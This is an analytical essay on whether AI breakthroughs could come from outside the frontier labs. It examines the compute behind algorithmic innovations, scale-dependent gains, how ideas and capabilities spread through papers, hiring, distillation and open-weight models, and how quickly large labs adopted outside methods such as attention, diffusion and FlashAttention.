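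The half that used less computing power also consists mostly of older work. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 on Barnett's list used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the transformer paper. Leaving out innovations with negligible compute, he found that the operations behind a typical innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of about 2.1. A dollar buys only about 1.3 times as much computing speed each year, so the cost of the operations behind an innovation has nearly doubled annually.

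If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs real training runs will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median team will use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Those chips would finish the work in twelve days at peak speed. 10^24 FLOP is a tenth to a hundredth of the computation it took to train a frontier model in 2025, so a neolab with a billion dollars could easily afford it, though few university groups could.

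It isn't clear that researchers need all this compute. Barnett found that teams with faster hardware used more operations, as one would expect if people run bigger experiments because they can. He thinks researchers short of compute would test ideas on smaller models, drop the unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of idea. The trend is therefore better evidence of how much compute well-equipped teams use than of the minimum a discovery requires. His list also leaves out post-training, which produced reasoning models.

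### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's count gives the same weight to a tiny saving in computing power as it does to the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead measured how much computing power each change saved, and whether the saving depended on the size of the training run.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method can be treated as a function of training scale. Suppose a developer trains a model with method A and C operations. If method B gives the same performance with C / f(C) operations, then f(C) is B's gain over A at that scale. If f(C) is 2 at every scale, method B halves the number of operations needed by a student and a frontier lab alike. For a scale-dependent method, f(C) rises with C, so the frontier lab saves a larger fraction of its operations than the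 student does.

The main test compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one fragment after another, whereas a transformer can process all the fragments at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern transformers of increasing size on web text, the largest with 29 million weights, and measured the error in predicting the next fragment. Part of that error will never go away, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest shrank steadily as compute grew, and they fitted it to the formula

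error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

where A is a constant for each design and α measures how quickly extra compute helps. They found α = 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The numbers look close, but setting the two errors equal and solving for f(C) gives a gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

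The fitted curves, extended to the compute of 2017, imply a gain of about 77-fold from the transformer. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the estimated gain from switching to an early version of the transformer is 352-fold. An advantage that keeps growing with compute can turn a saving into a breakthrough, because at some scale the old method would need more compute than anyone has to match the new one.

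The other scale-dependent change was the move to the Chinchilla scaling laws. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The two recipes give similar results at the scale of Kaplan's experiments but increasingly different results at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale.

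The other changes included were worth a combined factor of about 2.6. Multiplying the gains, 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, gives roughly 3,400 (3,360 before rounding). A fair way to divide the credit is to compare the logarithms of the gains, which add. By this measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the two scale-dependent changes together for 88%. An earlier version of the paper, described in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, extended the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and gave 91%, a figure that still circulates.

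The gains were much smaller at small scale. Compared with the LSTM, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Because the changes overlap, this is less than the 21.7 that the separate gains multiply to. Even with generous allowances for better data, better ways of dividing up text and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each fragment of text, the total gain for a group with a small budget stays below 100-fold. That is far less than the 22,000-fold improvement that an earlier study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

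The measurements are solid, but the estimates extrapolate far beyond them. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them, and today's largest runs are almost four orders larger still. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises this objection to the earlier version and adds that the way the gain depends on scale might itself change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues tested making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the curves fixed to the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two changes accounted for most of it in every case. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few people have studied how to tune large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

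Their treatment of mixture-of-experts may err in the other direction. They assumed a constant gain of 2, based on earlier papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In each study, the gain rose with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but if either is right, scale-dependent methods account for more than 88% of the progress.

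### Finding an idea and recognising its worth

The results are compatible because Barnett measured the computing power researchers used to develop a method and show that it worked, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the method helped when used at scale. Recognising an idea's importance can take much more computing power than finding it, since the experiment that produces the idea may be far too small to show how much it matters.

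In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted innovations into those that help at every scale and those whose main benefits appear with more compute. They tested several of them by training small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

Multi-query attention is the clearest example. In a standard transformer, each of several attention "heads" keeps its own record of the text so far. Multi-query attention saves memory by making the heads share one record. In the smaller model, it had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67, meaning that training took about one and a half times as much compute to reach the same error. In the larger model the gain was 0.93, close to break-even. Google later used the method in PaLM, and other developers used it in Falcon and StarCoder, because memory becomes a serious constraint when a large model writes long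 texts for many users.

This example needs qualification because the benefit of multi-query attention comes when a model generates text, and the original 2019 paper had already measured that as a twelvefold speed-up. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that researchers at the time worked mainly with small models, for which memory was not a major concern. A small group could therefore have measured the speed-up without seeing why it would matter. The training experiments also cover only two model sizes, one about twice as large as the other, and the method did no better than break even at either size.

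Rotary position embedding, FlashAttention and layer normalisation (a way of keeping a network's internal numbers in a stable range) helped at every scale, but their combined gain was 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues class all three as independent of scale, yet a small group that could test only the smaller model would have overestimated their gain in the larger one by nearly a factor of two.

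Researchers with little compute may pursue ideas that fail at larger scale and discard ideas that would work. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Forethought gives the example of filtering training data, which one study found helpful at low compute but harmful with enough compute. Small tests can also make good ideas look useless. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. Researchers may have had both ideas earlier, but they needed larger models to find out that they worked.

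Experiments on small models can mislead even a frontier lab. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's scaling laws partly to the small size of the models his team trained.

The transformer falls in between. Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the original paper that the transformer matched the best rival system at translating English into French with less than a twentieth of the compute. The first demonstration took little compute and was even persuasive, but it could not show that the transformer's lead would keep growing.

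Forethought also argues that scale makes good ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built version would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it. A lab that runs large experiments therefore needs less insight to spot a scale-dependent method than a group working with tiny models, where the method may perform only slightly better than existing ones, or slightly worse.

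Small groups can get around this by training a method at several small sizes and looking at the trend rather than at any single result. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, attributes this objection to Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress. Davidson adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can now afford frontier-scale runs. Gundlach and colleagues provide an unintended example. They found the difference between the LSTM and the transformer in three days with eight older Nvidia chips, although they knew what to look for and the researchers who compared the designs in 2017 did not.

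Josephson replies that "small" means something different at a frontier lab, where a modest experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running at peak speed for one day perform about 9 × 10^21 operations, enough to repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper more than two hundred times. A lab with that much computing power can judge a trend much better than a university group with one server.

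Because of this difference, outsiders are most likely to notice ideas that already work well at small scale, and frontier labs have an advantage in noticing the rest. An outsider is therefore less likely to make a breakthrough like the transformer and be the first to recognise it. This offers little reassurance if Byrnes is right that the next method will need far less compute than LLMs do, because a small group could then find the method, see its value and use it with the same few chips.

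### Failed experiments

Barnett's estimates cover only the experiments that researchers published. A team may try dozens of ideas before one works, and its paper usually describes only the one that did. He therefore calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that teams used, though a more careful team might have made the same discovery with less compute than he estimates.

If every success came with 99 failures that each used as much compute, the transformer would have taken about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s at peak speed could perform in about six days. Latent attention would have taken about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or more than sixty years on the same eight chips. Even with this many failures, a small group could still make the discoveries that need the least compute, but those that need the most would be far out of its reach. This calculation probably overstates the compute used by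 failures, because researchers usually stop a failing experiment early or try it first on a smaller model.

Researchers elsewhere also run many of the experiments that fail. If a hundred university groups each try one idea and one succeeds, the successful group has used very little computing power, though the field has used a hundred times as much.

Some useful experiments still take little computing power. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the published recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. No training run used more than 10^19 FLOP, about three hours on an H100 at peak speed. At that scale, better data had brought a twelvefold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. A small group could have tested most of these data improvements itself. However, Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter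 less in large models, which have room to learn from messier text. They also suspect that the model recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure.

### Whether AI research agents change the odds

An AI research agent can write code, run experiments and analyse the results with little supervision. Whether agents help a small group discover more depends on whether the group is short of chips or people.

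For experiments that need little computing power, a small team is short of people. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed could repeat all the training in the transformer paper eight or nine times a day. No small team can think up, program and interpret that many experiments, so much of the hardware's capacity goes unused unless the team tests each idea many times over. AI agents could do the work the team has no time for. According to Patel and Han, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly argued that many past improvements in training data were of a kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different collections and comparing the results.

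A group with eight H100s is short of chips for compute-heavy experiments. A project the size of the one that produced latent attention would keep those chips busy for more than a year at half speed, however many AI agents were available to analyse the results. Agents might save some compute by choosing better experiments or stopping bad ones sooner, but a large training run would still need a lot of it. Epoch AI expects compute to remain a strong limit on progress even if AI systems take over most of the research, partly because so many past gains came from scaling up a few methods.

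There is little direct evidence on small groups. Greenblatt's remark is a prediction, and people designed the experiments that prompted it. Frontier labs can use agents too, and a tool that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged, as Epoch AI argues about efficiency tricks in general. But an outsider can make a first demonstration without closing that gap if it tries the right idea before anyone else does, and cheap automated experiments give every outsider more attempts. These experiments help most with methods that can be shown to work on a few chips, which are also the methods a small group could most easily use.

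## Whether ideas spread more easily than chips

Discovering a new method is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. After Google published the transformer, any number of labs could use it without limiting Google's own use. But a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to others, and each additional chip requires money, space and electricity. People who worry about outside breakthroughs therefore argue that leading labs' discoveries soon reach everyone, while computing power stays with the labs that have it.

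Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can still get chips by smuggling them or renting them through the cloud. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview from March 2025, Amodei said that DeepSeek's relatively small stock included smuggled chips. He expects smuggling to fall behind as the leading labs build clusters that cost tens of billions of dollars. In 2025 Anthropic already spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The claim that compute doesn't spread is about right for the largest clusters, but much less true of the amounts a company can rent.

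### Papers, people and talk

Publication reaches the most people, and most of the methods that researchers have traced through large models spread this way. A paper can also reveal part of a discovery that someone else later keeps secret. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) traces OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, to chain-of-thought prompting. In effect, OpenAI trained into the model a technique that users had applied in their prompts. Google researchers had published the technique in 2022, so anyone trying to guess in 2024 how o1 worked already had an important clue.

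Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to recognise, in 2019 and 2020, that models would keep improving with more compute and data. Training a model then cost $1,000 or $10,000. He and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. OpenAI had already published its scaling laws, so the group's advantage was mostly its confidence that the trend would continue and its experience building GPT-3. Even with both, Anthropic took until mid-2023 to carry out one of the three largest training runs on record.

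*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, advises AI companies to make new employees certify that they hold no trade secrets from a former employer, and predicts more lawsuits. The advice is evidence that companies fear leaks, but it doesn't show how much leaks. Researchers also move both into and out of the big labs. Epoch AI gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral AI, but adds that many others leave universities for the big labs.

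Some knowledge spreads through conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), drew on a workshop with twenty experts, who worried most about people, including employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk. They pointed out that the transformer's attention mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Hard evidence of such leaks is scarce. Epoch AI reports having heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1 was announced. That is unconfirmed, but it shows that news of one lab's research reaches people outside it.

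### Rebuilding a method once it is known to work

A lab that keeps its method secret still has to show what its product can do. Epoch AI compares the effect on other labs to that of the four-minute mile, because once one lab succeeds, the others know that success is possible and put far more effort into it. They no longer have to spread that effort over many ideas that might all fail.

The best-documented case comes from biology. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind said little about how it worked, and biologists wondered whether anyone outside such a company could match it. They knew that the network went directly from a set of related protein sequences to a structure, used attention, and ended in a stage that treated a rotated protein as the same protein. But they didn't know the detailed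 architecture or how DeepMind had trained it, including the measure of error it used.

David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold in June 2021, a month before DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The group trained it for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of what AlphaFold 2 used. So within seven months an academic group with partial information had reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

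The copy then spread faster than the original had. Scientists submitted more than 4,500 proteins to the Institute for Protein Design's web server in a month, according to the institute's *RoseTTAFold* (2021). According to a news report quoted in a message-board thread also titled *RoseTTAFold* (2021), people downloaded the code 250 times in roughly its first two weeks. In the same report, CASP co-founder John Moult predicted that within two years everyone would be doing as well as DeepMind or better, which he said usually happens after a breakthrough of this kind.

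Baker's group, however, had spent years on protein structure, and its supporters included Microsoft and the US National Institutes of Health. The work also used little compute by the standards of language models.

Reasoning models are a harder test of the claim, because the developers copying them had to match a frontier language model. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone could download, in January 2025. Several other labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. The tenfold difference is uncertain because the guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage.

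Most of the compute used to train R1 went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that DeepSeek already had. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves less than a fifth of the total for teaching R1 to reason. A developer that already had a good base model could therefore adopt the new idea with relatively little extra compute. DeepSeek also had a lot of money to spend. It reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run, but that figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

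*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4 for more than a year, until Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion weights. Rivals matched o1 in four months. GPT-4's lead probably owed a great deal to the size of its training run, while o1's rested mainly on a new method. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but these fit the claim that ideas spread more easily than chips. The four months may understate the real delay, since OpenAI had presumably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

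### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy what a stronger model can do by training on its outputs, without knowing how that model was built.

Distillation doesn't need many outputs from the original model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or about four billion fragments of text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It says MiniMax collected at least ten million exchanges, which Epoch AI thinks could amount to 100 billion fragments, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1's smaller versions. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it is widely accepted that the technique works.

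How well distillation works depends on which abilities a developer wants to copy. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%, so it kept much of the mathematics but lost more than half of the science. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and by far more for a narrow range. Distillation would probably narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it.

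A lab can also close this channel by keeping its most powerful model for its own use or for selected customers, which leaves outsiders little to copy from. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, says that wide-ranging reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own trial and error. A developer would still have to build and run that training itself.

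### Secrets worth a hundred million dollars

Amodei said of the leading labs' algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". That figure is plausible, since a change that saves a tenth of a billion-dollar training budget is worth $100 million. He was talking about Chinese industrial espionage, and was sure that people were trying to steal these secrets. He said they might be succeeding, but gave no example of a successful theft.

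Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view through a more careful analysis. Some insights fit into a few sentences, while others, such as a complete training system, take tens of thousands of lines of code. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, and the most important ones can be among the smallest. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are also in documents, on laptops and in the heads of everyone who needs them for work.

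In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that the labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should have treated their work as a matter of national security. The RAND report sets out five levels of security. The lowest two amount to good ordinary practice, and a company could reach the third by formally classifying its information and running a programme to detect disloyal insiders. The top two would require isolated, shielded facilities, background checks to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Labs might need government help to reach those levels.

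From the second level up, each level depends on giving fewer people full information, which hinders research at the higher levels. A lab that stops its teams from talking to each other will probably find fewer ideas worth protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. They note that some insights keep their value for years, while rivals independently discover others within weeks.

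A thief who gets a model's weights can run the model that day. A stolen training method could be worth more in the long run because the thief can use it to train every later model, but that requires chips, data and engineers. A thief who lacks them can still sell the method to someone who has them.

### How far open models lag behind

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is the closest thing to a regular measurement of how fast AI capability spreads. Epoch AI estimates that this gap averaged four months from January to May 2026, up slightly from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

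To get this figure, Epoch AI combined the results of many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The test is generous to open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of repeated resamplings of the scores. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months.

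Other measurements fall in the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index, from the company Artificial Analysis. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of hacking skills in July 2026, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer, more specialised tests.

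| What the test measured | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| General ability, yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking skills, AISI as reported by The Decoder | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
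| Hacking skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures are probably too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, four months would become nearly eight. According to the same analysis, some private testers may run open models through outside services that degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap. Closed labs also hold back some of their best models, which the index cannot include.

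Benchmarks may also be a poor measure of usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

The lag measures how soon comparable models appear, which only indirectly shows how soon ideas spread. A developer may know a method for months before it has the chips to use it, and the final training run might take another three months. Conversely, a developer can use distillation to produce a comparable model without ever learning the method. Open-weight models also don't all come from outside the frontier labs, since OpenAI and Google have released some.

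Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as much, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Amodei has said that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, better methods alone would take about 21 months to cut the cost elevenfold. The lag alone doesn't show whether Moonshot had help, perhaps from distillation or unusually good methods, whether the benchmarks overstate K2.5's ability, or whether the estimate for GPT-5 is too high.

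### What a copied idea leaves out

RoseTTAFold's ten-point shortfall gives a fair idea of what the outline of a method leaves out. The missing part is know-how, much of it unwritten, such as which variant of a method works, which settings make training unstable, and which promising results will vanish in a bigger model. Schiestle and Imbrie argue that not only big labs but also smaller companies building products around existing models develop this knowledge, and they want governments to protect such companies as a source of future advances.

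A developer can replace missing know-how with experiments, but these take compute. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, and takes this as a sign that they need a lot of compute for research despite copying. Some of those experiments may test the companies' own ideas, which would make the figures weaker evidence about copying.

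Growing secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn, although some companies have become more open. Alibaba keeps its best models closed but releases most of the others. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example.

Epoch AI's main objection is that a big lab can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read the big lab's, so the tenfold gap in compute remains. Economists do find that companies benefit from each other's research. In one study, a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a company's market value. Epoch AI acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable, but doubts that an effect of that size could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

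Sharing a scale-dependent method can even widen the gap between developers. Suppose two developers switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, and one has ten times the other's compute. If the gap is measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each developer's model, the switch widens it from 10 times to about 24 times, on the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured (10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24). Both developers gain, but the one with more compute gains more, provided the measured curves hold at larger scale.

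### Which parts of the claim hold

The evidence supports the claim that ideas spread more easily than chips when outsiders can see the ideas working. Developers that already have chips, a good base model and people who know how to train one adopt such ideas within months. A university group without those things learns of them on the same day but can do much less with them, unless the method needs very little compute, as Byrnes expects the next one will.

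The evidence is much weaker for ideas that leave no outward sign. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the concept of a reasoning model, which rivals could see at once, with a subtle training trick that nobody outside the company would notice. Lists of leaks omit the secrets that labs have kept, so the known cases make leaking look faster and more common than it is.

Epoch AI is probably right that a developer with a tenth of the compute will not take the lead by copying. But how dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, not on whether its developer is ahead. If today's best closed models are dangerous, a developer six months behind will have equally dangerous models in six months.

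If a safety-focused lab makes a dangerous breakthrough first, less careful developers may have their own version within a year, so it matters less whether the breakthrough happens inside or outside such a lab. The lab's caution mostly gives others time to prepare. AISI describes the lag in hacking skills as a period when defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders get no such period if an outsider immediately releases the weights of a dangerous new model.

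## How fast large labs have taken up outside ideas

The main reply to the worry about outside breakthroughs is that large labs take them up quickly. A large lab reads the paper, reproduces the method and trains a bigger model with it, perhaps before the inventors have raised the money to do the same. So even if a university made the next breakthrough, a safety-focused lab would still build the first dangerous system with it.

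The strength of this reply depends on the adoption lag, the time between the first public demonstration of a method and its use in a leading lab's large model. In that time, someone at the lab has to notice the method and persuade colleagues to work on it. Engineers then have to rebuild it in the lab's own software and test it at larger and larger scale, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones. Finally, the lab has to train a new model with it, for which Epoch AI allows about three months.

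Five methods that began outside the leading labs give an idea of how long all this takes.

### Attention in Google Translate

The best-documented case is neural attention. Early translation networks compressed each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. The network in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead kept a separate list for each word of the original. For each word it wrote, it took a weighted average of those lists, giving the most weight to the most relevant words.

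"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate", published in September 2014, compared a new translation network that used attention with a similar one that didn't, training each for about five days. On BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, the new network scored 26.75 from English into French and the other scored 17.82. Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.30. The new network scored slightly higher than Moses only after longer training, and only on sentences with no words outside its vocabulary, so a company with a working translation product had little reason to switch yet.

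Google's own researchers published a neural translation network without attention in the same year, but the company began its project to put neural translation into Google Translate only in September 2015, according to Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*. The team had its first results on production data in February 2016 and launched Chinese-to-English translation in September 2016. By August 2017 the new system covered 97 languages. Schuster gives the time to launch as 13.5 months, apparently counting to the release of eight languages in November 2016. The team had expected to need three years.

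Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe an attention module "similar to" the Montreal one and list three problems that had kept neural translation out of products: it was slow, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. The team split rare words into fragments and penalised translations that skipped parts of the original. To speed up training across several chips, they changed which layers the attention mechanism connected. Schuster reports that the team cut the time to translate a sentence from ten seconds to 0.2 seconds in two months. Human raters judged that the finished system made 60% fewer errors on average than the old one.

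*A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) reports that, at launch, Google's neural translation system handled every Chinese-to-English request on the company's web and mobile apps, about 18 million a day.

The lag was two years. Google had no project for the first year. In the second, it spent five months getting results on its own data and seven making the system good enough to launch. Training took very little of that time, since a basic English-to-French model needed about six days on 96 chips. Once the project existed, the team took up outside ideas faster. Its network used residual connections, which Microsoft had published nine months before the launch.

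### Diffusion in image generators

Large labs took much longer to adopt diffusion. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published the method in March 2015, but for five years most work on generating images used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. In June 2020 a Berkeley team showed that diffusion could produce pictures of comparable quality.

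OpenAI then adopted diffusion quickly. Its first image generator, DALL-E, announced in January 2021, did not use it. In May 2021 two OpenAI researchers reported that diffusion models beat the adversarial networks on standard tests, and in April 2022 the company announced DALL-E 2, which was built around diffusion. Google announced its own diffusion generator, Imagen, the following month.

The lag is therefore seven years from the first paper and 22 months from the Berkeley pictures. The seven years mostly reflect how long it took anyone to make the method work well. The 22 months are a better guide to how quickly a large lab adopts a method that plainly works, and they are close to the two years that attention took.

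### FlashAttention

In attention, a model compares every fragment of text with every other one, which gives an N × N table of numbers for N fragments. The standard software wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back, so the chip spent much of its time waiting. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) divided the work into tiles small enough for the fast on-chip memory and never stored the full table.

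Dao and colleagues posted the FlashAttention paper in May 2022 and released the code. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention took slightly more arithmetic than the standard way of computing attention (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion). But it moved 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3, and it ran in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

Meta used part of the method within nine months. *LLaMA*, its February 2023 paper on the first Llama models, reports that Meta's attention code took its backward pass, the stage that works out how to adjust the weights, from Dao's paper. In March 2023, version 2.0 of PyTorch, a free software library that many AI researchers use, included a FlashAttention routine, so anyone could use the method without writing special code. In July, *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reported that many organisations and research labs had adopted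 the original method. Dao is describing his own invention, but the claim fits the other evidence.

Labs adopted FlashAttention with little of the usual delay. Because it gives the same answer as standard attention, a lab could check it on one chip in an afternoon, without training a large model to find out whether quality suffered. Labs could also copy the code instead of rebuilding it. Dao and colleagues note that many earlier methods, which approximated attention to reduce arithmetic, had not caught on, mainly because they ignored the time it takes to move data and often ran no faster in practice. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, the FlashAttention family now computes exact attention at speeds competitive with the approximations.

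The gains also depended on the length of the text. Dao measured training speed on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with and without FlashAttention. On passages of about 2,000 tokens, the first version raised the speed by a third. On passages four times as long, the first version more than doubled the speed and the second tripled it. A lab training on short passages could have waited a year without losing much.

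### Mamba and Muon

Mamba is the more ambitious of the two because its inventors proposed it as an alternative to the transformer. It is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Doubling the length of the text doubles Mamba's computation but roughly quadruples attention's. Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao, the FlashAttention researcher then at Princeton, published Mamba in December 2023 and tested it in language models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

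Less than four months later, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba, a model with 52 billion weights that kept some attention layers and used Mamba for the rest. Nvidia and IBM have since released similar hybrids. Mamba was proposed as a replacement for the transformer, but developers have mostly used it as a component of one. This is one way large labs could adopt a rival architecture without relying on it entirely.

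Muon is an alternative to Adam and AdamW, which adjust each of a network's weights separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a grid and evens out each update to them so that a few directions don't dominate. Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed it in a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight H100s, and first set a record with it in October 2024. In February 2025, Moonshot reported that, with two adjustments, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW on larger models. In July 2025, Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, though it had to add another fix to keep training stable.

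In both cases, the first company to publish a large model that used the method was much smaller than a frontier lab, so the cases are poor evidence that the richest labs take up every outside idea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer describe how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell when, or whether, they used either method.

### Buying the inventors

A lab can also hire the people who made the discovery. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest with the network that started the deep learning boom, and formed a company called DNNresearch that had no products. Google bought it in March 2013, about five months after the win. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, was the first author of Google's 2014 paper on neural translation. Google also bought DeepMind a month after its deep Q-learning paper, and OpenAI hired Keller Jordan soon after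 he introduced the Muon optimizer.

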